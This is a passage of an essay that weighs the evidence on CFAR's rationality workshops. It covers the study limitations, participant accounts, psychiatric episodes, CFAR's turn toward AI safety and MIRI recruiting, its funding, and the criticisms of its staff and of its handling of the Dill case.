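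The last problem is that nearly all the measures are self-reported. Keys argues that people who flatter themselves would do so in both surveys, so the effect should cancel out. He accepts that it won't cancel out where the workshop has changed people's idea of the right answer. CFAR teaches attendees to plan for obstacles and to treat emotions as useful, so he puts less weight on the two largest effects, 0.45 and 0.41. The same doubt applies to the rate at which attendees acquired techniques, because they had just spent four days learning to notice when a technique works.

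To avoid relying only on self-reports, CFAR asked two friends of each participant to fill in a survey before the workshop and again about a year later. When the study came out, Keys was finishing the data collection and promised the results, but CFAR does not appear to have published them. Even without a control group, they would have been better evidence than another round of self-reports.

### The 2012 trial

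CFAR once ran a randomised trial. In the summer of 2012 it admitted 15 applicants at random, kept 17 others as a control group, and surveyed everyone again about a year later. It has published only a short summary. Emotional stability (p = 0.002) and self-efficacy (p = 0.007) improved, though both were measured with very short questionnaires. Income, happiness and exercise did not visibly improve.

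With groups this small, a simple comparison would probably miss any effect much below one standard deviation, which is four times the conscientiousness gain in 2015. The null results are therefore weak evidence that the workshop had no effect. The two positive results are also doubtful, because CFAR asked many questions and was likely to get some positive results by chance. Keys makes this point himself and regards the 2015 study partly as a second test of the two findings. Both traits rose again in that study, emotional stability by 0.13 and self-efficacy by 0.16, but it had no control group.

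For a while CFAR claimed on its website to be breaking new ground with randomised trials of rationality training. When a reader pointed out that it had not published any, CFAR agreed that it should not make the claim.

CFAR had also recruited a second comparison group in 2012, from LessWrong and without randomising, and had not published that group's results either. After the 2015 study, someone who had been in a 2012 control group complained that this silence made the new data harder to trust. Keys replied that CFAR had thought the randomised trial too small to be informative, but that withholding the results had been a mistake, and he promised to post them. The full results do not seem to have appeared. CFAR had expected to run another randomised trial in 2015 but apparently never did.

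The complaint is fair. A small trial with unclear results is weak evidence, but when an organisation publishes only its encouraging study, readers cannot tell how selective the rest of its evidence is.

### What should CFAR measure?

In May 2016 CFAR tried a different measure, more closely tied to its goal of improving the world. It surveyed its alumni, and staff judged from each reply whether the person was now on a high-impact path, whether that path was much better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. Eighteen percent met all three conditions.

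*No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* criticises this approach because people had to look back and construct a story about what the workshop had done for them. Nobody outside CFAR uses the measure, so it cannot show whether a workshop works better than another course. The post proposes using standard personality scales and Raven's Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual patterns. Its author had not yet heard of the 2015 study. A reader replied that Raven's was an odd choice because almost every attempt to raise that kind of intelligence by training had failed.

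Keys said in the discussion that he saw the standard scales mainly as a sanity check on whether the workshop was doing anything. They were not much use for improving it. The results came months late, a single workshop had too few people to give a clear signal, and an instructor could not use a personality scale to judge whether a new version of the class on trigger-action plans was better than the old one. CFAR was also not trying to raise conscientiousness for its own sake.

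This is a good reason for instructors to use other feedback, but someone deciding whether to pay several thousand dollars wants the sanity check. Keys said he was analysing another couple of years of data, which CFAR does not appear to have published. In its 2025 announcement, CFAR listed what data to collect among its "unsolved puzzles" and asked readers for suggestions. *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program*, on CFAR's website, reports that the first new workshop "went quite well".

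### What participants say

Ben Kuhn, then a student who ran Harvard's effective altruism group, attended in May 2013. About a month afterwards, in *CFAR workshop*, he called going one of the best decisions he had made. A year later, he was still very glad he went and gave more specific reasons (Kuhn, 2014). He had built a system of reminders and regular reviews, so he hardly ever forgot appointments or left important tasks too late, as he used to. He had stopped eating starchy dinners after noticing that they ruined his concentration when he was short of sleep. He had left a choir and held singing parties instead, because he realised that he liked singing with people but disliked rehearsing. He had also found a job through other alumni.

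However, Kuhn rarely used some of the techniques he had learned, and he found the material on probability unhelpful. He did not think he had become much better at reasoning, except that he had more time and energy for it. This fits the 2015 study quite well, since the clearest gains there were also in work and organisation. Kuhn adds that some of the changes might have happened anyway, or after an unstructured holiday in California with similar people.

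The participant who made the comparison with antidepressants posted the newest detailed account, *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, in February 2026. They had flown from Australia to attend the workshop in Austin. Talking through research problems with instructors during Questing saved the author at least 20 hours of work. The author could probably have got the same advice elsewhere, but doubts the subject would have come up. The classes varied a lot, and some of the more theoretical ones went over the author's head. Counting the day of flights, the author was not sure the trip had been worth it overall.

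A guest at one of the free Prague workshops in 2022 liked the people and the atmosphere, and valued the time set aside for problems that everyone had been putting off. The guest saw no special "rationality magic" in the techniques, and suspected that the group's high expectations helped some people but were unhealthy for others. They also asked what CFAR had learned from the Prague series.

People who write such accounts are self-selected. Attendees who got nothing from the workshop have less reason to write one, and those who came to harm may not want to.

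### Mania and psychosis

The worst known outcomes are psychiatric. In the discussion under CFAR's 2025 announcement, Salamon wrote that about 1,800 people had attended its events of four and a half days or longer, and that she knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or shortly after an event. The first was at an early workshop, in a man who had had a milder episode a couple of years earlier, after reading the Sequences. The second, in about 2018, was in someone who may have had an earlier, milder episode under stress. That person used cannabis from another guest during the evening of experiments with inhibitions, which seemed to set off the episode.

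Two in 1,800 is about one in 900. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 250 and one in 7,400. The count also includes only the cases Salamon heard about, and she might not have heard about someone who fell ill after going home.

For comparison, Salamon knew of one episode among people whom CFAR had accepted but who had not yet attended. This suggests that applicants may be a vulnerable group to begin with, but three cases are too few to show much. Even if waiting for a workshop and attending one were equally risky, at least two of three episodes would be among attendees half the time. We also don't know how long people waited. If they typically waited for months, one episode during the wait would be a much lower rate than two in the days around a workshop.

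The timing looks suspicious. If "shortly after" means within two weeks of arriving, one case per 900 people in that time is equivalent to about one in 35 over a year, which would be very high for almost any group. Something about going to a workshop may well have helped bring on the episodes. It could be the techniques, lost sleep, travel, constant company or, in the second case, cannabis.

Adele Lopez, a LessWrong user, thought the community was far too calm about these cases of psychosis. Rationality is largely the skill of telling what is real, which a person in psychosis can no longer do. Lopez therefore argued that a good rationality workshop ought to make psychosis less likely, and that even occasional cases should make its organisers stop and find out what is wrong. Lopez suspected that the danger lies in drastic changes to a person's self-image, especially when other people push for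 them. The organisers should look for a cause even if the community attracts vulnerable people, just as a good martial arts teacher would look for the exercise responsible if several students with weak knees tore the same ligament.

Salamon replied that she had spent perhaps 200 hours over fifteen years trying to understand the problem. People who run meditation retreats and other psychological workshops had told her they see such episodes too. She guessed that mania and psychosis often start when a mind is trying to reorganise itself. Another reader compared the techniques to advanced software that lets experts do more but that beginners can break their computers with.

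These replies help explain how a rationality workshop could harm someone, but they don't make the workshop safer. Lopez's inference is not certain, since practice at weighing evidence may not help a person who has stopped sleeping. The practical point still holds, and Salamon partly accepted it, agreeing that she could have started looking earlier for mental habits that make people more robust. Lopez was not sure that CFAR's workshops were riskier than the rest of the community.

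After the first episode, CFAR began screening applicants for instability and training instructors to spot warning signs. At about one in three workshops, staff noticed a participant who worried them, often someone who was sleeping badly and felt close to solving a lifelong problem, and encouraged that person to rest or skip classes. Most of these cases were minor, but at that rate there would have been about twenty over roughly sixty workshops, so counting only the two full episodes misses most of the times staff were concerned.

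Salamon also suspects that some guests suffered subtler damage to their skills, outlook or tastes, which neither they nor CFAR could easily track. She still thinks the workshops were probably good for people on the whole, but calls attending one "a somewhat risky activity" compared with a weekend of tennis.

CFAR warns people with a history of mania or psychosis, and it now asks all guests to leave cannabis and other recreational drugs at home. The warning can only help people who know they are vulnerable. Both of the guests who became ill had shown some earlier sign, but Salamon is unsure whether one of those signs counted as an episode.

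## How did AI risk shape the workshop, and what do its critics say?

Salamon always meant the workshop to do more than help its participants. She began working on AI risk in 2008, when she estimates the field had about twenty people doing the equivalent of five full-time jobs. In CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post, she writes that she built CFAR, at first on Yudkowsky's suggestion, so that people working on AI risk would feel less cut off from everyone around them.

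The 2012 minicamps still legally belonged to MIRI and included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from the official programme. Salamon has said that AI risk remained a large part of her motivation, though probably not of Galef's. It led her to try to keep control of the organisation, influenced whom she admitted, and made her want classes on probability, which she thought would help people follow the argument about AI.

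### The change of focus in 2016

On 3 December 2016 Salamon announced a new focus on AI safety in a LessWrong post, "CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety". The post drew 88 comments, according to LessWrong's index page *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*. A number of people told her that CFAR should stay "cause-neutral", teaching good thinking without favouring any one cause. Several of them cared about AI safety but feared that an open focus on it would put off the varied guests CFAR needed.

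Salamon replied nine days later in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016). She promised that CFAR would give guests all the information they wanted, even if staff thought some of it misleading, and introduce them to skilled thinkers of any opinion. It would also avoid methods that worked less well when guests knew the reasoning behind them. She admitted that she had "goofed" with Galef and Smith, who joined in 2012 to build a cause-neutral organisation, and blamed poor planning rather than deceit. Galef's next project, initially within CFAR, was to lead Double Crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia. Salamon said the project would take no position on AI.

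The most detailed objection came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended a minicamp in 2011. If CFAR's staff and most of their friends agree that AI risk matters most, the lawyer argued, they will be tempted to discover and teach only habits of thought that lead to that conclusion. AI risk also provides almost no feedback. People who work on global warming can check the average temperature, but people who have spent ten years on AI risk have no such number, so they cannot easily tell whether their thinking techniques are any good. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run some seminars for AI researchers but expected to stop donating if it did nothing else. Another donor did stop, while others said they would continue.

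Supporters replied that people can plan together more easily when each knows the others are committed to the same goal, and that CFAR could not offer this while calling itself neutral. That is a real advantage, but it doesn't answer the lawyer, since a committed group can still be wrong together. Salamon later moved towards the lawyer's second point. One of her 2025 principles is that CFAR should not run on large sacrifices unless the people making them can see for themselves whether they are doing any good.

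### Did CFAR help with AI risk?

A month after the change of focus, CFAR (2017) published case studies of alumni whose work was relevant to existential risk, mainly through AI safety. The case studies covered MIRI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies) and Arbital (an online discussion platform). CFAR tried to compare what these alumni had done with what it guessed they would have done without encountering CFAR.

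A supporter had already told the story of FLI in the discussion of Salamon's post. Elon Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety because FLI had brought him together with leading AI researchers at a conference. The supporter wrote that FLI could hold the conference because CFAR had inspired many FLI volunteers and FLI's leaders had attended CFAR. The story is plausible, but CFAR's share of the credit depends on whether FLI would have found equally good volunteers without CFAR, and no one can check that.

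CFAR also picked people who were doing work it approved of, so the case studies could not count careers that made the danger worse. At least one alumnus describes such a career in a comment on CFAR's announcement of the 2025 workshops. They recall enjoying a workshop ten years earlier, which finally got them to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. They now think this was a bad effect of the workshop and aren't sure they have made up for it since. They also suspect that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the AI researchers who worry least about catastrophe.

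A single comment cannot show how common this is. Still, any estimate of CFAR's effect on AI risk would have to weigh such careers against the successes, and the net effect could be helpful or harmful. Salamon hopes that teaching guests to trust their own judgement will weaken the rationalist community's "tendency to enable AI companies", but says this is only a hope.

### Recruiting for MIRI

CFAR recruited openly through separate programmes. In July 2015 it ran a three-week summer fellowship for MIRI. In February 2018 the two organisations held the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop. They held seven more that year and many in 2019. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, these workshops combined rationality classes, loosely similar to CFAR's, with discussions of forecasting, the technical problems of AI safety and possible lines of research.

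Unlike the mainline workshop, AIRCS was openly part of a hiring process. Someone who worked on it said in the 2025 discussion that its website described it as recruitment for MIRI, and that most or all participants had probably passed a technical interview before they came. Staff and participants then assessed each other, and participants got used to the culture. About a quarter of the programme was Circling, a group exercise in which people talk about what they feel and notice in one another's company.

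This made the workshop an odd job interview. The same commenter remembered spending days in deep personal conversation with a participant, trying to support them, and then deciding fairly quickly in a staff meeting that the participant wasn't good enough. The staff knew about this tension and discussed it. The commenter knew of nobody the staff had exploited or treated badly, and thought the unhappy participants mostly felt they had wasted their time. However, people who hoped for a job at MIRI had good reason to hide any distress from the people assessing them.

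CFAR always did more than recruit. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), a public question-and-answer session, it offered to explain why it did so much recruiting and education for research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) but would not be happy doing only that.

### Who paid

According to Salamon, most of CFAR's donations before 2020 came from donors concerned about AI risk. She said they gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI and, to a lesser extent, for other AI safety groups, or because they expected CFAR to help in some other way.

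Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, made six grants to CFAR between 2016 and 2020, totalling about $3.6 million. About $2.4 million was general support, and the other $1.2 million was for summer programmes, mainly one for high-school students. When it made its first general grant, of $1,035,000 over two years, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had doubts about CFAR's management and had seen only limited improvement. The one possible exception it named was the 2015 fellowship, which it understood had been fairly successful at finding staff for MIRI. In February 2020 it made a final grant of $375,000, enough to run CFAR for about a year.

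FLI, one of the organisations in CFAR's case studies, also funded CFAR. In 2015 it recommended a grant of $111,757 for a workshop for 45 promising AI students. This funding is a further reason to treat the case studies as an argument for supporting CFAR rather than an independent evaluation.

CFAR could therefore lose a great deal of money if it stopped being useful to AI safety, whereas a participant who got little from a workshop cost it at most a refund. This doesn't show that donors dictated what happened in mainline classes.

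### Salamon's criticism of the old workshops

Salamon now says that she could not bring herself to run the old workshops again. She was frightened about AI risk all the time, and although she tried to take an interest in the guests, she was also there to "make progress" on AI. She thought the guests most worth her attention or inviting back were those who might do good work on AI safety, meaning people with ability in mathematics or computer science who thought in ways that suited MIRI. Next came people who might donate, organise the alumni or spread CFAR's culture. She was too tired to care much about other guests, such as someone who was good at making things and could have taught the staff something new.

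She thinks that she and other leaders passed these standards on to the alumni, and that this made the alumni community narrower. Staff also claimed more authority than she now thinks they deserved, and encouraged guests to expect that an expert would do something to them. Many guests wanted this, because they had come to the workshop to be made more rational and so better at doing good.

The sense of emergency did more damage outside the workshops. Salamon writes that she harmed people by trying to reason with parts of their minds that could not cope with outside pressure. Most of these people were not mainline guests. They typically believed that their lives would not matter unless they worked somewhere like CFAR or MIRI, and so could not face losing jobs that most people would have quit. Staff also used CFAR's techniques to get more work out of one another, and Salamon now regards some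 of this as unwholesome.

She also says that, because she was trying to claim that CFAR did everything in the best possible way, she used to feel she could respond to public criticism only by changing the plan, proving the critic wrong, or preventing such criticism in future, for instance by withholding information about how CFAR worked. She feared that even a few vocal critics would destroy the staff's morale. This is a good reason to discount CFAR's reputation before 2020, since some people who might have questioned it did not have the facts.

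### The purpose since 2025

CFAR says it no longer designs its work to recruit people to AI safety, win them over to better AI policies or bring about any particular future for AI. Salamon says her reasons for running it "do and don't relate to AI safety". She no longer asks guests or staff to give up part of their well-being because it might help with AI in the long run. She says they should come if the workshops interest them, and continue only while they can see that it is good for them.

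Jack Carroll, who taught in both periods, said after the November 2025 workshop that it was the first time they had liked the guests instead of feeling at war with them. When a reader found this sad, Carroll called the phrase an exaggeration but said there had been real pressure in the old days to represent CFAR and its impressive skills, which led to a lot of hiding between classes. In November, Carroll felt no need to sell anything. Carroll's social anxiety had also eased by then, so changes at CFAR don't explain all of the difference.

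The new purpose is probably better for guests, because no one has to weigh their interests against reducing AI risk. It also makes failure easier for CFAR to recognize, because under the old purpose staff could always tell themselves that a disappointing workshop might still have produced one important AI researcher.

### Duncan Sabien's warning

Sabien, the former curriculum director who wrote the handbook, said in the discussion of the 2025 announcement that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He had had no dealings with CFAR since leaving and made no confident prediction about the new workshops, but he had worked there at the same time as many of the current staff.

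His main criticism is that some staff did not reliably put guests' interests first. He says he saw for himself that they had other agendas, often not openly stated and not only about AI, which could push a guest's interests to second or third place or lower. He thinks this was not a problem for at least 95% of guests, but that occasionally a staff member saw some interesting use for a person and tried to manoeuvre them into it. He argues that a workshop makes this easier because guests spend days away from home questioning their goals and habits under instructors of higher status. In June 2022 he emailed at least one of the people he was worried about, urging them to leave any such project to others, and got no reply.

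Salamon denied it. She said she had always felt a duty of care, and that she generally told guests when she had an agenda relevant to her dealings with them, such as recruiting for AI safety. She thought her mistakes were in how she set up the community and its shared beliefs, not in neglecting what she owed to individuals. One reader objected that people who disclose a conflict of interest are usually no less biased than those who don't. Salamon accepted that this might be true. The person who had worked on AIRCS said her account broadly matched their experience of working with her.

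Sabien gave no examples. He said that he did not want to damage the social fabric needlessly, and that he was being as specific as he could under constraints he would rather not have. Another reader argued that leaving out the details would keep the accusation against CFAR unresolved indefinitely, because people needed them to decide for themselves whether the behaviour was serious, and CFAR needed them to answer or fix it.

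Salamon's own account confirms part of Sabien's charge, that she had an agenda at the workshops and gave more attention to guests who fitted it better. The worse part, that staff hid their aims and manipulated people, remains unproven. The many satisfied guests do little to refute it, because Sabien says that most people were fine. If 2% of about 1,800 guests had the experience he describes, that would be 36 people, and the average satisfaction score would hardly move. But a claim about a small, unidentified minority is very hard to disprove, so CFAR's failure to disprove it is not a sign of guilt.

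Other former staff were much more positive. Adam Scholl and Renshin, also known as Lauren Lee, both welcomed the restart. A former employee who had also been a guest and a volunteer mentor said CFAR had given them more self-confidence, common sense and willingness to disagree openly. Leah, another former instructor, used to say she taught "defensive driving for your brain". She remembered that some colleagues were clearly there to reduce existential risk, which was not her reason. Instructors evidently had different motives, so Sabien's negative account and these positive ones may all be accurate.

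### Did CFAR teach deference?

Tsvi, a LessWrong user, found CFAR very helpful but thought that it quite often damaged people's thinking, because it did not do nearly enough to treat newcomers as authors of the group's story. If newcomers instead adopt the leaders' view of what matters, a group can seem to agree when most of its members have only copied a few people. This could happen even if every instructor meant well. Tsvi thought CFAR had tried several fixes without addressing the underlying problem.

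Salamon largely agreed, and said this difficulty was more or less why the restart took five years. She compares deference to playing chess moves that a friend recommends. When an opponent exploits a bad move, the player learns less about what was wrong with their own thinking than if they had chosen the move themselves. She also fears that guests who practise letting an instructor tell them what to do with their minds may later do the same for someone running a cult, and says she speaks from experience.

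CFAR's remedy is to present instructors as fellow hobbyists who have tested some classes, and to tell guests to try things using their own judgement. A participant from a 2018 workshop doubted that this could fully work while designated teachers instruct students they will probably never see again. Another reader thought guests might be confused if CFAR promised an exchange between equals but still had techniques it wanted to teach. Salamon replied to the participant that people can pass on a tradition of skill without treating students as objects to be fixed. That seems right, since good craft teachers do it, but guests have only four and a half days to find out where the teacher is wrong, while an apprentice has months. According to Salamon, Tsvi remains mostly pessimistic about the new plans.

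### Whom CFAR lets in

In September 2018, after public allegations of abuse against Brent Dill, a member of the community, CFAR disbanded the volunteer council that handled disputes among its alumni. It said the council had made poor decisions about the case. Telleen-Lawton, then executive director, apologised and said that if CFAR had given the council too little support and oversight, the fault was CFAR's.

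CFAR published a fuller account of its mistakes in March 2019. Most of the staff had known nothing of the allegations before they became public, and none had known all of them. But CFAR concluded that it had long had enough evidence to suspect that Dill might be harmful, and should have investigated. Instead it had let him attend and help at several events, which it thought had probably made him look more trustworthy. "CFAR messed up badly here," it wrote. Because of the case, CFAR did not run a fundraiser in 2018. A $150,000 grant from an effective altruist fund in April 2019 helped it avoid major cuts.

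CFAR's leaders faced other accusations in 2019. That November, four people in Guy Fawkes masks protested at the site of an alumni reunion in California. Police closed miles of highway and arrested the protesters, and the reunion resumed the next day. In December, Pete Michaud, the former executive director, publicly defended Salamon against accusations he called untrue.

CFAR now tells guests that it can't vouch for everyone they will meet. Salamon says that she is not very good at spotting bad character, that the team may not be either, and that CFAR does not intend to avoid risk at all costs. CFAR will turn away people whose character it doubts, but she advises alumni to remember that some strangers are more trustworthy than others. After the Dill case, this is more honest than promising safety, although it leaves guests partly responsible for judging people they have just met.

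Valentine Smith's possible return will test how CFAR makes such decisions. About seven years before the 2025 fundraiser, CFAR announced that he would hold no further staff or volunteer roles but could remain in the alumni community. Salamon's fundraising post does not explain that decision. She says that she and others have worked closely with him for two years at a CFAR spin-off and found it comfortable and productive. She also says it would help to have someone else who saw the early failures. Her one stated reservation is that he has more charisma than CFAR now wants in an instructor. She included the plan in the post so that objectors could decline to donate or urge others to do the same.
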